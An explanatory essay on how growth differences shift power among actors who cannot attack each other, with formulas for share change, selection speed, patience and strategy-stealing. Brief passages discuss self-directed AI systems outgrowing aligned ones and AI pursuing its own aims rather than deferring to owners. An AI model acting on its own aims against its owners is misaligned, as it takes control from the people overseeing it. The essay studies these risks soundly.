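# How Fast Competition Shifts Power Among Actors Who Cannot Attack Each Other, and Whether Agreement Can Come First

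## What is left to compete over when no one can attack?

States, companies and other groups can compete without violence. Even where each can keep everything it owns, those that grow faster come to make up more of the total, and those that grow more slowly come to matter less. Since the early 2000s, a small literature in philosophy and economics has treated this process as one way the world could end up somewhere hardly anyone wanted. Some of the same writers have hoped that very strong defences would offer a way out, because a community that nobody can conquer can apparently live as it likes. But such defences don't stop a slow-growing community from losing influence. How serious this problem is depends largely on how long faster growth takes to make the slower groups unimportant, and on what those groups can get done before then. Rapid economic growth driven by artificial intelligence could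 leave them much less time.

Suppose two countries have equal output and neither can invade the other. One grows at 2% a year and the other at 3%. After seventy years the slower country produces about four times as much as it did at the start, and the other has taken nothing from it, but its share of their combined output has fallen from a half to a third. After two hundred years it produces more than fifty times as much as at the start, but its share is about 12%. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that if the US economy had grown at 1.5% a year from 1950 to 2020, instead of around 3%, it would have ended the period roughly the size of Germany's.

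Both countries in the example are secure actors. A secure actor is a state, company, group or AI-run organisation that others cannot profitably attack or rob. Actors are secure because of a defensive advantage, which means that protecting resources costs much less than seizing them. An actor's share is its fraction of total output or resources. The growth gap is the difference between two actors' yearly growth rates (strictly, their continuous rates), which is one percentage point in the example. Competitive selection is the undirected process by which actors or practices that grow faster come to make up more of the total.

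Actors who dislike where this is heading might respond in two ways. They can coordinate, which means binding themselves to a joint policy, such as a limit on some practice or a division of unclaimed resources. They can also reflect, which means working out what they want before committing their resources.

### Growth, conquest and races

Conquest moves resources from the loser to the winner, and can do so within a season. Selection by growth shifts power without any such transfer, because one party adds resources faster than the other. The gap between their growth rates sets the pace, and the slower party may be content with every year of the change.

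A small actor loses ground in relative terms only if it also grows more slowly than its larger rivals. As Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) points out, US output is about eight times British output, and if both economies grow at the same steady rate, the ratio will still be eight in a century. The essay examines whether the country that leads in AI could, "without acting aggressively towards other countries", pull so far ahead economically that it gains a "decisive strategic advantage". This means a lead large enough for complete world domination, an outcome people normally associate with winning a war.

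Unlike selection by growth, a race to a decisive weapon has an end, and a great deal depends on who finishes first. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* models something close to such a race. Firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do almost all human work as well or more cheaply. Speed raises a firm's chance of arriving first but leaves less for safety, and above a critical market size the firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value. Under selection by growth, a country that speeds up ten years late has lost some share but can still stop losing more, and a country that is ahead must keep growing faster than the others to keep gaining. Among actors who really are secure, a race to a weapon would have no prize, because the weapon would not work.

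### Where the worry comes from

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the worry its modern form. He argued against what he called the Panglossian view that evolution, having produced minds and culture, will keep leading somewhere good. He imagined a society of uploads, human minds that run as software on computers. Some of them start buying mental functions, such as arithmetic and language, from different specialist suppliers, and eventually even buy decisions about their own lives. Others prefer to do these things themselves. They are less efficient, so they lose out over time, and the result could be an enormously wealthy economy with nobody conscious left to enjoy it. In a milder version, the workers stay conscious, but competition has eliminated play, love and art and left only drudgery.

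Bostrom claimed that nobody has good grounds for ruling this out as the default outcome, though he did not claim that it is the default. If it is, he claimed, only a "singleton" could prevent it, meaning a world order with a single decision-making power at the top. A single country that subsidised the good life within its own borders would still face selection between countries, and those that put everything into output would outperform it.

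In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition between actors takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad, but it must differ persistently and significantly from what the dominant actors would have chosen beforehand, had they been able to. A compromise that leaves everyone half satisfied still counts as chosen. His main example is the spread of farming. Farmers got more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers did, so they had greater numbers when the two groups fought. Over thousands of years farming took over nearly everywhere, although early farmers were sicker and worse fed than the people they displaced.

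On Assadi's account any one of three conditions could prevent a repeat. A world government could ban practices that pay off in competition but that people do not want. Strong multilateral coordination could do the same job without a government. He borrows an example from Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources: the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, divided their waters into numbered spots and each moved along one spot a day, so that anyone who cheated was sitting in somebody else's place and that person had every reason to object. Or a strong defensive advantage could allow each community to ignore its competitors. None of these guarantees a chosen future. The claim is that without any of them nobody could avoid an evolutionary one, and this yields a lower bound:

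P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Assadi does not argue for particular numbers, but someone who puts each factor at one half has to accept a probability of at least one in eight.

### Why defence is supposed to be enough

World government and multilateral coordination are both solutions to a collective action problem, in which one party gets the benefit of an act while a wider group bears part of the harm, so everybody does too much of it. Both solutions work by changing what others do, which a strong enough defence makes unnecessary. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi asks the listener to picture five states that cannot attack one another and can therefore largely ignore what the others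 are doing. It does not matter much what makes them safe. It could be a bomb able to destroy the whole world, if every state had one, though Assadi accepts that "defensive" is a strange word for it.

His historical example is the Andaman Islands, in the Indian Ocean. Farmers displaced hunter-gatherers from the arable land of the major continents, but the Andamanese went on hunting and gathering without needing a treaty, because distance kept farmers from competing with them until ships could reach the islands.

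The example of the Andaman Islanders supports less than it seems to. The islanders controlled only their own islands, and while they stayed as they were, the rest of the world filled up with farms and later with factories. Their share of the world's population shrank without any fighting. Then, in 1858, the British founded a permanent settlement at Port Blair. Perhaps 3,500 Great Andamanese, one of the islands' peoples, were alive at the time; in 2020 there were 59. The Sentinelese, who have a small island of their own, still drive strangers off, but the Indian state also protects the area where they live.

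Assadi writes that defence helps, provided that an actor can disregard its rivals "without ceding the opportunity to determine what will happen". A community can be safe at home and still fail that test. When his interviewer suggested that some groups might spread faster than others, Assadi agreed that this could happen without any fighting. Suppose that whoever reaches a star first keeps it for good, and nobody may use violence. Selection could still favour people who care only about grabbing stars. If that is right, the lower bound above may be well below the true probability, since the world could have its strong defensive advantage and still drift.

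Assadi raises a different caveat, which is that people might have to forgo present consumption for benefits far in the future if defence is to remove the need for coordination. The reason seems to be a strategy he credits to Carl Shulman, another writer on the long-term future. A group with uncompetitive tastes can compete as hard as anyone for now, by saving and expanding, and turn to what it cares about once it is safe from its adversaries. If it does this properly, it loses no ground. But until then it can't live in the way it set out to protect, and Assadi is uncertain whether people would be willing to wait.

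### What an actor can lose

Bostrom distinguished two senses in which one type of agent can be "outcompeted". The more efficient type may gradually obtain what the others own, until the others run out of resources and die. Or the others may live on indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the population and of the world's wealth steadily declines. Later in the same paper, he says that a power that puts the good life ahead of output ends up marginal or extinct, or has to drop its policies. Good defences protect to very different degrees against a shrinking share, a loss of security and a change in one's own ways.

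An actor that cannot be attacked can still see its share of the world shrink. Whether this matters depends on what the actor wants. A community that cares only about its own valley loses nothing if the rest of the world grows a thousandfold, and Bostrom allows that competitors who reduce the share of the people he sympathises with could still be a net benefit if they enlarge the total enough. But an actor that cares how the world as a whole turns out does lose something, because it will never get to direct what others reach first. Bostrom counts this lost opportunity as a disaster even where nobody robs anybody. Share is also an imperfect guide to influence. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but as Assadi notes, its nuclear weapons and the artillery it has within range of Seoul give it far more than a twentieth of South Korea's political weight.

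Everything else here rests on the assumption that actors are secure, and they can lose that security. A defence that holds against an equal may not hold against a rival a hundred times larger. The Andamanese lost their security to people they had never fought, whose ships had kept improving. A rival may not even need force. Bostrom mentions a subtler kind of robbery, in which the powerful get governments to pass laws that favour them.

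An actor's values or practices can change even if its borders don't. A country may choose to give up a custom that holds it back in competition. Bostrom thought that powers which saw themselves falling behind might give up some of what makes life good long before anyone conquered them, so selection would have effects early. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a similar pressure on states that build AI, where those that do not put accumulating power first are likely to lose influence to those that do, even if the AI is faithful to its makers' aims. At present this pressure is often weak. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels. Assadi thinks this hurts them economically, but no competitor has made them stop.

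In other cases, selection happens inside the actor without anyone making a decision. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) formally models this in a population of AI systems, some aligned with humans and some self-directed. Once the penalties that kept self-directed systems out of use have disappeared, and if humans treat all types alike, every aligned type declines on average relative to the fully self-directed one. The decline is faster when more generations of AI fit into a single human generation. This selection cannot create new types, so if the fastest-growing type is missing from the population, it stays missing until someone introduces it. A secure actor therefore has some protection if it monitors which systems it lets in, though monitoring takes resources.

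An actor can often trade one of these losses for another. If it refuses to change its ways, it loses share, but if it changes them, it may keep its share and lose what it wanted the share for. Being secure from attack at least lets it choose, and take some time to decide.

Security from attack gives actors enough time only if they can agree, or make up their minds, before selection has shifted the shares decisively. If two equal countries spend ten years negotiating a limit on whatever makes one of them grow faster, a growth gap of one percentage point reduces the slower country's share from 50% to about 47.5%, so it can sign from much the same position as it started in. A gap of thirty points, far beyond anything large economies have known, leaves it with less than 5% after the same ten years, and the other side then has little reason to sign. The same arithmetic applies to a country that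 falls behind because it has stopped to reflect. Bostrom warned that where minds can copy themselves, the "long run" may be quite short.

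## How quickly does a difference in growth become a difference in share?

Anyone who knows the sizes of two secure actors and how fast each is growing can work out how long the "long run" is, provided the rates stay the same. Suppose the faster actor has size A and the slower one size B, and they grow at continuous yearly rates a and b. A continuous rate assumes that growth compounds at every moment and not just once a year. For ordinary economies this hardly matters, since growth of 3% a year is a continuous rate of 2.96%. But an economy that doubles every month ends the year 4,096 times as large as it began, and its continuous rate is only about 832% a year. After t years the two sizes are

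A × e^(at) and B × e^(bt)

and the faster actor's odds, meaning its size divided by the other's, are

odds = (A/B) × e^((a − b)t)

Whatever growth the two have in common cancels out, and only the growth gap, d = a − b, remains. Taking natural logarithms turns the repeated multiplication into addition:

ln(odds) = ln(A/B) + d × t

So the logarithm of the odds rises in a straight line, by d every year. An actor with a share p has odds of p/(1 − p), and the time it needs to get from a share p0 to a share p1 is therefore

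t = [ln(p1/(1 − p1)) − ln(p0/(1 − p0))] / d

A share of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, whose natural logarithm is −2.197, and a share of 90% is odds of 9 to 1, whose natural logarithm is +2.197. The difference is 4.394, so with a growth gap of one percentage point a year (d = 0.01), a share takes 439 years to rise from 10% to 90%. The worked figures here and below are original calculations unless credited to a named author.

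Biologists measure selection in the same way. Chevin (2010), in *On measuring selection in experimental evolution*, defines the strength of selection between two genotypes as the rate at which the logarithm of their ratio changes. This equals the difference in their growth rates if neither affects the other. *Spatial competition constrains resistance to targeted cancer therapy* uses the same method to predict how fast one cell line will gain on another from their growth rates. The prediction requires that the lines grow exponentially and do not interact. Countries do interact, most obviously when a slower-growing country copies a faster-growing one.

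The share itself does not rise in a straight line. It follows an S-shaped curve, and its yearly change is

p × (1 − p) × d

At a share of 50%, the share changes each year by a quarter of the growth gap. At 10% or 90% it changes by 9% of the gap, and at 1% by only about 1%. A newcomer growing one point a year faster than its competitors therefore gains about a hundredth of a point of share each year when it has 1% of the total, and a quarter of a point when it has half. Marchetti and Nakicenovic (1979), in *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model*, fitted this kind of curve to the market shares of wood, coal, oil and gas. They found that a new energy source took about a hundred years to go from 1% to 50% of the world market, and remarked that its competitors would see little change in the first fifty. By the formula, the newcomer would have about 9% of the market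 at the halfway point, although the ratio of its share to everyone else's would have been growing at the same rate throughout.

| Growth gap (percentage points a year) | From 10% to 90% | From 50% to 90% | From 50% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4,394 years | 2,197 years | 4,595 years |
| 1 | 439 years | 220 years | 460 years |
| 10 | 44 years | 22 years | 46 years |
| 100 | 4.4 years | 2.2 years | 4.6 years |

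A small starting share delays a faster-growing actor but does not stop it. An actor that grows one percentage point a year faster than the rest takes 220 years to go from 10% of the total to half. If it starts with a hundredth of that share, 0.1%, it takes 691 years, about three times as long.

### More than two actors

When there are many actors, the logarithm of the ratio between any two of them still changes in a straight line, at the gap between those two, whatever the others do. But an actor's share of the whole depends on everybody. A share is a fraction, with the actor's size on top and the total underneath, and a fraction grows at the rate of its top minus the rate of its bottom. The total grows at the average of all the actors' growth rates, with each actor counting in proportion to its current share. So

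yearly change in an actor's share = its share × (its growth rate − the average growth rate)

This is the replicator equation. *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (Baez, 2021) derives it for any number of types of self-replicating thing. The types need not be biological. *Relative Entropy in Biological Systems* (Baez and Pollard, 2015) gives the example of restaurants, with chains as the types. With only two actors, the faster one's lead over the average is (1 − p) × d, and the equation reduces to the formula for the S-shaped curve.

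An actor gains share only while it grows faster than the average, and the average rises as faster-growing actors take up more of the total. An actor in the middle can therefore gain share for a long time and then lose it. Take three countries with 60%, 35% and 5% of world output, growing at 1%, 2% and 3% a year. Average growth starts at 1.45%, so the middle country gains share at first. Its share peaks at about 50% after 124 years, when average growth reaches 2%. By year 300 its share has fallen to about 25%, and the country that started with 5% has more than 70%. Because the middle country's share rises throughout the first century, it could not tell from that share alone that a decline was coming.

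Baez also shows that if every actor's growth rate is constant, the average growth rate rises at a speed equal to the variance of the growth rates, which is the average squared distance from the mean (again weighted by share). In the three-country example, the world economy's growth rate initially rises by about a third of a percentage point per century, although no country's growth rate changes. Selection stops when there is no variance left, which *Population Genetics and Evolution* (2018) points out happens once the fastest-growing type has taken over. Baez concludes that variance brings change but may not bring "progress", because if growth rates depend on how large the actors have become, the average may stay flat or fall even as shares shift.

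When a country is compared with the rest of the world, the straight line for log odds is exact only if all the other countries grow at the same rate. If they don't, the faster-growing ones make up more and more of the group, and the group's growth rate gradually rises. The leader's odds still rise, but by a smaller percentage each year, so the times in the table are somewhat too short.

Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, a survey of how markets shift wealth between traders, criticize models that use the replicator equation to describe how traders pick up rules from one another. They suspect that modellers choose the equation because it is available and traditional in game theory. The objection is fair where people imitate, because a practice need not spread by imitation at the rate set by the gap in growth rates. It does not apply to accumulated wealth or output,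 where the equation follows from the definition of a share. The assumption most likely to fail there is that the growth rates stay constant.

### Handicaps that scale with growth and handicaps that do not

How large the gap is may depend on how fast everyone is growing. Suppose a community reinvests only nine-tenths as much of its income as its rivals do, and that growth is proportional to reinvestment. It then grows at 2.7% a year when they grow at 3%, and at 27% when they grow at 30%. This is a proportional handicap, h, of 10%. If the faster actor grows at a rate g, the gap is h × g, and going from 10% to 90% takes 4.394/(h × g) years. The faster actor doubles in size every 0.693/g years (0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2). If we divide the first number by the second, g disappears:

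number of doublings = 4.394/(0.693 × h) ≈ 6.3/h

If the slower actor has a 10% handicap, the faster actor must double about 63 times to complete the shift, however long each doubling takes. At 3% growth a year, a doubling takes 23 years and the shift takes about 1,465 years. Forethought thinks it plausible that, with the best possible technology, both cognitive labour and physical infrastructure could double in "mere weeks". At one doubling a month, the shift would take about 5 years.

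After sixty-three doublings, the faster actor is about ten billion billion times its original size, and the slower one is more than a hundred million billion times its own. If the resources for that much growth run out first, a small proportional handicap may never matter much.

Chevin found that experimenters often got the conversion into doublings slightly wrong. Many divided one microbe's growth rate by another's and read the result as the advantage per generation. For organisms that reproduce by splitting in two, this overstates selection by a factor of about 1.44, because a generation is one doubling, which takes 0.693/g years, not 1/g. With a 10% handicap, the same mistake would give 44 doublings instead of 63. Ratios of growth rates are also misleading about calendar time. A country growing at 3% gains on one growing at 2% exactly as fast as a country growing at 31% gains on one growing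 at 30%, although the faster rate is 50% higher in the first pair and only about 3% higher in the second.

Other handicaps are fixed and do not grow with the general growth rate. In the simplest market that Blume and Easley describe, each trader consumes a set fraction of its wealth every period and invests the rest. If one trader consumes 4% of its wealth a year and another 3%, and they hold the same investments, the first falls behind the second by about 1% a year, whether the investments return 5% or 500%. The second trader therefore takes 439 years to go from 10% to 90% of their combined wealth, whether the economy grows 3% a year or doubles every month. Measured in doublings of the economy, selection is much slower when growth is faster, taking more than 5,000 doublings instead of about 19.

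So a community that lives off its income and a community that lives off its capital may lose share at very different speeds in the future, even if they are falling behind at the same speed today. When the world grows at 3% a year, a proportional handicap of 10% and a fixed handicap of 0.3 points have the same effect, and the faster actor reaches its 90% share after 1,465 years. If growth speeds up to one doubling a month, the same shift takes about 5 years under the proportional handicap but still takes 1,465 years under the fixed one. A real handicap could well combine both kinds, and the proportional part would then come to dominate as growth accelerated. Nobody can tell from a single period of steady growth which kind of handicap an actor has.

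### Gaps that close

All these times assume that the gap in growth rates lasts. To go from 10% to 90%, an actor has to accumulate 439 percentage points of extra growth, which takes 439 years if it grows one point a year faster, or 44 years if it grows ten points faster. If the gap closes after twenty years, the actor's share stays at the level it has reached by then.

Differences in growth between countries have usually faded quickly. Pritchett and Summers (2014), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, compared countries' growth in output per head from one decade to the next since 1950. The correlation between adjacent decades was between 0.24 and 0.36. With two decades in between, it was 0.15 in one comparison and about zero in the other. On average, a country that grew one point a year faster than others in one decade grew only about 0.3 points a year faster in the next. If the lead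 kept shrinking at that rate, it would add up to about 14 points of extra growth, enough to take a country from half of the total to about 54%, and no lead of ordinary size would ever become decisive.

The formula can also test forecasts. Pritchett and Summers cite American intelligence scenarios in which China's share of the world economy rises from 6.4% in 2010 to between 17% and 23% in 2030. That would require China to outgrow the rest of the world by 5.5 to 7.4 percentage points a year for twenty years. They argue that forecasters are too ready to assume such a run, though they do not say it is impossible. In one of their examples, Paul Samuelson's 1961 textbook, Samuelson gave the Soviet Union a substantial chance of overtaking the American economy by the 1980s.

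Müller, Stock and Watson (2019), in *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics*, used data on 113 countries over up to 118 years. They found that growth rates vary a good deal over decades, while relative levels of income per head are very persistent. In their model, a country's distance from the common world path shrinks extremely slowly, with half-lives mostly between 78 and 502 years. A rich country can thus stay rich for centuries without the ever-widening lead that selection would require. Their forecasts for the next hundred years are very uncertain.

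This is good evidence against assuming that any particular country's boom will continue. It is weaker evidence about an actor that refuses on principle to adopt whatever makes its rivals grow, because most countries have been eager to catch up. Both studies also concern output per head, while a country's share of the world economy depends on its population too.

### Random variation

Growth is erratic even when the underlying gap is permanent. The usual model is geometric Brownian motion, in which a steady trend combines with random shocks, and the typical size of a year's shocks is called the volatility. Over t years a growth gap d adds d × t to the logarithm of the odds. The shocks partly cancel one another, so their typical total effect grows only with the square root of time, as volatility × √t. The trend outweighs the noise once

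t > (volatility/gap)²

Peters (2009), in *Optimal leverage from non-ergodicity*, derived this waiting time for a single investment. It is about 4.6 years with figures close to those of the American stock market, and Peters warned that comparing two similar portfolios requires a much longer record. For two actors whose growth rates differ by half a percentage point a year, with a volatility of 5%, the formula gives 100 years. This is the volatility of the ratio between the two actors' sizes, so a shock that hits both equally doesn't add to it.

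Even after those 100 years, the faster actor has about a one in six chance of holding a smaller share than it started with. After 400 years the chance is about 2%. Waiting for evidence is a problem for a secure actor that hopes to negotiate. If it starts level with its rival and waits for a century of evidence that it is the slower of the two, its share will have dropped from 50% to about 38% on the central expectation.

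Large gaps are much easier to detect. At the same volatility, a gap of 10 points outweighs the noise within three months, while the share takes 44 years to go from 10% to 90%. A gap of 0.1 points takes 2,500 years to outweigh the noise, more than half of the 4,394 years the shift takes. Real disturbances can also last longer than a model of independent shocks implies. *The Automobile Road to Technological Change* (Nakicenovic, 1986) plots the log odds of different fuels in the United States, which sometimes strayed from their straight lines for over two decades before returning.

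Peters and Klein (2012), in *Ergodicity breaking in geometric Brownian motion*, show that the uncertainty in a measured growth rate shrinks only with the square root of the length of the record. With a volatility of 5%, twenty-five years of data leave a measured gap uncertain by about one percentage point in either direction. Volatility also lowers long-run growth by half its square, because a fall of 20% followed by a rise of 20% leaves an actor 4% poorer. In Peters and Klein's illustration, the average over many imagined histories grows by 5% a year, while the typical single history shrinks by 5% a year. If two actors had the same average yearly growth but volatilities of 5% and 20%, their long-run growth rates would differ by nearly 1.9 percentage points a year. The gap in the formula therefore has to be the gap between long-run rates, after the deduction for volatility.

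Noise delays selection but doesn't prevent it. In Blume and Easley's market, the logarithm of the ratio between two traders' wealth moves by a steady drift plus random changes that average out to zero. Any trader with a worse drift than another's eventually holds a share of total wealth close to zero. But for a secure actor with a small handicap, this may take so long that other events determine what happens to it first.

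### Which share is decisive?

With a growth gap of one percentage point, an actor that starts with 10% of the total reaches 50% after 220 years, 90% after 439 and 99% after 679. Each further tenfold increase in its odds takes another 230 years. Arithmetic can't settle which of these shares matters most, but the choice changes the time only about threefold, whereas plausible growth gaps differ by a factor of a thousand.

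How much influence an actor gets from its share depends on the setting. In the market that Blume and Easley describe, the price of a security that pays out if some event occurs is the average of the traders' beliefs about how likely the event is, weighted by wealth. A trader with 10% of the wealth therefore has 10% of the influence on the price, and there is no threshold. An actor whose influence works like this loses most of it in the middle of the S-shaped curve. If it grows one percentage point a year more slowly than its competitor, its influence falls from 50% to 10% in the first 220 years and by only another nine percentage points in the next 240.

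Forethought treats more than 99% of world output as the end point of outgrowing the world, but argues that the important threshold is 50% if growth keeps accelerating and larger economies grow faster. A country or trading bloc with more than half of world output could then cut the others off and still outgrow them, while one with less than half would lose if the rest traded among themselves. Forethought also asks whether a country with 60% of world output could seize more than 90% of the solar system's resources, and is unsure. If it could, and two countries started level with growth rates one percentage point apart, the leader would reach that 60% share in about 41 years, instead of the 220 it would need to reach 90% by growth alone.

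An advantage in defence, by contrast, can lower the share of resources an actor needs to stay safe. If a defender needs one unit of resources for every hundred that an attacker spends, a community with 1% of the total is still safe from a rival with the other 99%. A small loss of share would matter more in a joint institution. If two countries with equal output agreed to settle their common affairs by majority vote, with votes weighted by output, the slower-growing one would lose every disputed vote from the first year.

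## Why would secure actors grow at different rates, and can the slower copy the faster?

Growth gaps between countries have mostly faded within a few decades, partly because those behind wanted to catch up. A gap could last for centuries if the slower actor cannot or will not copy the faster one. For an actor that is safe from attack, unwillingness may be the more common reason. It may prefer to spend its wealth now, avoid certain risks, keep certain rules or look after people who produce little, and each of these preferences can slow its growth.

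### Where a lasting gap could come from

Two foundations that each start with $100 billion and earn 5% a year will grow at different rates if one reinvests everything and the other gives away 1% of its wealth every year. The second grows at only 4%. After a century it has about $5 trillion and the first has about $13.2 trillion, so the second's share of their combined wealth has fallen from half to 28%. It has also given away about $1.2 trillion, which it may well consider a good use of the money.

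How much an actor spends depends partly on its patience. In the standard economic model of saving, the wealth of someone who lives off investments grows at a yearly rate of

(r − ρ)/σ

where r is the return on the investments. The discount rate, ρ, is the rate at which benefits count for less the later they come. The last term, σ, measures how much the person dislikes having far less in one year than in another. Someone with a high σ who expects to be rich later will spend more today to even things out.

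Suppose σ is 1 for two actors, but one has a discount rate of 1% and the other 2%. The more impatient actor grows one percentage point a year more slowly, whatever the return. Now suppose both have a discount rate of 1%, but σ is 1 for the first and 2 for the second. They grow at 4% and 2% when the return is 5%, and at 100% and 50% when it is 101%. A stronger wish to even out consumption therefore reduces growth roughly in proportion, so the actor with the higher σ loses far more share per year when growth is fast.

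Differences in patience alone can leave one household owning all the capital. Frank Ramsey, who devised the original model, conjectured that society would eventually divide into patient households who own all the capital and impatient ones who own none. Mitra and Sorger (2013) proved this for a fixed number of households that cannot borrow, and showed that the most patient household owns all the capital after a finite time. As capital accumulates, its return falls until only the most patient household still thinks it worth holding, while the others run down their savings and live on their wages. The outcome is efficient, meaning that nobody could gain without somebody else losing, so there is no bargain that all the households would prefer.

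The result is less extreme when new people keep arriving. Bouché and Pakhnin, in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, study an economy that newcomers enter without wealth, and find that less patient people can sometimes keep some capital permanently. Intuitively, a growing population keeps needing more capital, so the return stays high enough for moderately patient people to go on saving.

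Ramsey's impatient households still earned wages. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel consider what would happen if machines did all the work. They expect inequality to keep rising until the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors control nearly everything. They also accept Thomas Piketty's observation that the fortunes of the rich grow faster, partly because the rich save more but mainly because large fortunes cost less per dollar to manage and so earn higher returns. A small actor cannot get those higher returns just by becoming more patient, but it could pool its money with others.

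Appetite for risk also affects growth, but taking more risk doesn't always increase it. Suppose a risky investment returns five points a year more than a safe one on average, with a volatility of 20%. An actor that puts half its wealth into it gains 2.5 points in average return and loses 0.5 to volatility, leaving 2 points of extra growth a year. An actor that borrows a little to hold 125% of its wealth in the risky investment gains just over 3.1 points, the maximum. One that borrows enough to hold 250% gains nothing. The cautious actor therefore gives up about 1.1 points a year, and the heaviest borrower gives up all 3.1. An actor that cared only about the average outcome across all possible histories would borrow as much as possible and would probably be ruined.

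Looking after vulnerable people may not create a lasting gap in growth rates. Suppose a community earns 5% a year on its wealth and spends a constant sum, equal to 1% of its original wealth, on keeping its members alive and well. Paying that sum every year forever is equivalent to giving up 20% of its wealth at the start. If it began level with a rival that earned the same return without this expense, its share of their combined wealth would fall from 50% towards 44%, but no further. If both earned 50% a year, the expense would be equivalent to giving up only 2% at the start. But people who grow richer usually want better care, and if the community raises its spending in step with its wealth, it loses a full percentage point of growth every year, like the foundation.

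How much slower a community grows also depends on whether its members insist on doing the work themselves. In a 2025 talk on whether good values can survive competition, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith said he expects human labour to become uncompetitive in almost every job once AGI exists, but he does not think this makes human values uncompetitive. Parents who hire a guard for their children use someone else's labour to protect what they care about, and people could use AI in the same way. A community could then keep pace if its members lived as owners and left the work to AI, but not if they insisted on doing it themselves.

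Moral limits work differently, because they close off opportunities. A community that refuses to deceive its customers, or to use a production method that causes suffering, gives up some of the best returns. If faster economic growth brings more of these opportunities, the handicap is proportional to the growth rate. Some limits probably make up for the lost returns, since people prefer to deal with those they can trust. Liberal societies have done well economically, but Carlsmith warns that a century or so of success is thin evidence about all the political arrangements that could eventually arise under competition.

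Finally, an actor may have to spend resources to preserve its values. If it cares what its successors will want, it has to check them before handing over power, whether they are children, new staff or AI systems. An actor that is content with almost any successor can skip the checks and expand sooner. Assadi gives reasons why the checks might come to require few resources. AI systems need not age or die, digital error correction could preserve even very complex values, and if a system's goals did drift, its owners might be able to restore an earlier version. But error correction helps only with making faithful copies, and competitors will want successors that are better than the original. The faster designs improve, the more often a careful actor has to stop and check, so this handicap could also grow with the general growth rate.

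### The case for gathering first and spending later

Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that an actor with generous aims could expand first and postpone most of what those aims require. He imagined two civilisations that start spreading through an empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people who lead rich and happy lives, while the Locusts only want to expand as fast as possible. Both send out probes that build more probes wherever they land. The Eudaimonians can travel at nearly full speed until they reach the farthest galaxies within their range, and only then start using their resources to create good lives.

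Until then, their probes differ only in carrying instructions for what to do at the end. Shulman guessed that these instructions would add about a billionth to the data on board and might slow a probe by a trillionth. Over ten billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall behind by a hundredth of a light-year, much less than the chance variation in distances between stars. Even a handicap this small would eventually decide an endless race, but Shulman pointed out that only a limited number of galaxies are within reach.

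Paul Christiano made a more general argument in 2013, which goes roughly like this:

1. Whatever an actor wants the far future to contain, resources will help it to bring that about.
2. An actor that can plan will therefore gather and protect resources first, and spend them on its aims later.
3. It can pass its aims on to its successors.
4. Among actors like this, kind aims are no more of a handicap than selfish ones.
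5. But actors who care more about the present will spend sooner, and so they will grow more slowly.

*Should we expect the future to be good?* (Crawford, 2024) quotes Christiano's conclusion that "What natural selection selects for is patience." Patient investors end up with more of the wealth. People who care about later generations may have more children, and people who care about government a century from now will use their political influence to shape it instead of trying to win this year's fight. He expected preferences about one's own near future to gradually lose influence to preferences about the long run.

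Selfish people can be patient, however. Someone who expects to live for a million years might save as carefully as any altruist, although a person who wants a pleasant old age will spend everything within a lifetime. Christiano allowed for this by restricting his claim to a narrow idea of personal identity.

If Christiano is right, it is puzzling that evolution has produced so many creatures that look after themselves. His explanation is that animals act on drives that tend to make them multiply, rather than working backwards from distant goals, so evolution could favour expansion only by favouring creatures with an appetite for it. Human institutions have a similar difficulty. A foundation that wants to last for generations has to hire its staff from the general population, and their values gradually pull the foundation's values back towards the average. He hoped that machines or better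 organisations might expand purely as a means to an end and hand down their aims intact. His second and third premises therefore describe something hardly any actor in history has managed.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019) later named and defined the central idea. The assumption is that for any strategy an AI with bad aims might use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that gains them about as much "flexible influence", meaning influence they can later use for any purpose. More broadly, it holds that actors with good values can gather resources in the same ways as anyone else. The name comes from a proof that in games such as Hex, where an extra move never hurts, the second player cannot have a winning strategy because the first player could steal it.

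The researcher Wei Dai objected that people are not ideal strategists. They make mistakes, and they may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. An AI system that defers to its owners even when they are mistaken will do worse than one that pursues its own aims unhindered. Christiano replied that the owners could leave the choice of strategy to the system. They could tell it to acquire flexible influence and keep that influence under their control.

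Dai also objected that humans might care too little about the long run. Christiano thought that this would give an AI system with a longer view a one-time advantage, without changing how the competition goes from then on. If humans and an AI system start with equal resources, and the humans spend half of theirs on the present before they begin to compete in earnest, the human share drops from 50% to a third and then stays there. Dai replied that even one such loss could mean losing much of the future's potential value. Christiano agreed that people might squander their position, for example by handing resources to an AI system because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

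### Contests that bargaining can settle, and others it can't

Carlsmith thinks the strategy-stealing assumption may well fail in important ways. He sets aside the difficulty of getting AI systems to pursue their owners' aims, since an actor's aims could be a handicap even if that difficulty disappeared. He also distinguishes two problems that people often confuse. In the first, competition leaves every party worse off than some available alternative, as in an arms race between states that would all prefer smaller arsenals. In the second, competition puts good values at a disadvantage even without such waste.

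A standard economic model of contests makes the difference clearer. Two actors each own 100 units of resources, and an unclaimed territory is worth 200. Each gets a share of the territory equal to its share of their total spending on claiming it. If both want to end up with as much as possible, each spends 50 and gets half of the territory, finishing with 150. If they had agreed to divide the territory evenly instead, each would have finished with 200. Both would gain from an agreement, and they need only a way to trust each other to keep it.

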